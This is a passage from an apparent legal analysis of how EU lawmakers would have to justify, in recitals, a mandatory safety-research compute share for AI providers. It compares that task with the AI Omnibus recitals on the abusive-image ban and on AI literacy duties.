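Parliament and the Council would have to explain all this in the law's recitals. In the recent Omnibus, they used a single paragraph, recital 14, to justify the ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The recital first states that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It then sets out the ban's aim and the Charter rights it protects, including human dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. It calls the ban "closely tailored" because the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and because providers whose systems are not meant for such material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures against it. It concludes that the ban respects the essence of both freedoms, has a basis in law and is proportionate.

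A court would not accept that last statement just because the legislature wrote it down. The recital is more useful where it connects each limit on the ban to a specific feature of the text. Under Recital 12, measures are adequate if they follow the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and their reasonableness depends on the specific system. A provider can therefore defend itself by showing what it did and how well it worked.

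A recital for the safety share could copy the opening almost word for word. It could admit the interference with Article 16, cite the rights to life and physical integrity, and refer to the incidents of 2026. It could also say that the floor leaves four fifths of a provider's research compute free and lets the provider choose its safety projects. The drafters would struggle to write the sentence on tailoring for the simple 20 percent version, because the percentage applies to every provider regardless of its models' risks. If the law included the five design features, the drafters could cite them there.

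Parliament and the Council would also need to explain why they chose a particular percentage. Recital 14 needed no such explanation because a ban on abusive images involves no percentage. The explanation could cite providers' verified safety shares, the projects that lacked compute and the reasons for rejecting 10 and 30 percent. If Parliament and the Council could not provide this evidence, they would do better to start with a disclosure requirement.

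Recital 8 of the same law would help the company's lawyers. The original AI Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to support their learning, partly because a single strict rule "would not be suitable for all types of providers and deployers". That duty mostly affected smaller firms and involved much lower stakes, so the comparison would not win the case. But it shows that in July 2026 the legislature considered a uniform requirement a poor fit for companies that differ widely, and defenders of a uniform safety share would have to explain why AI developers are different.
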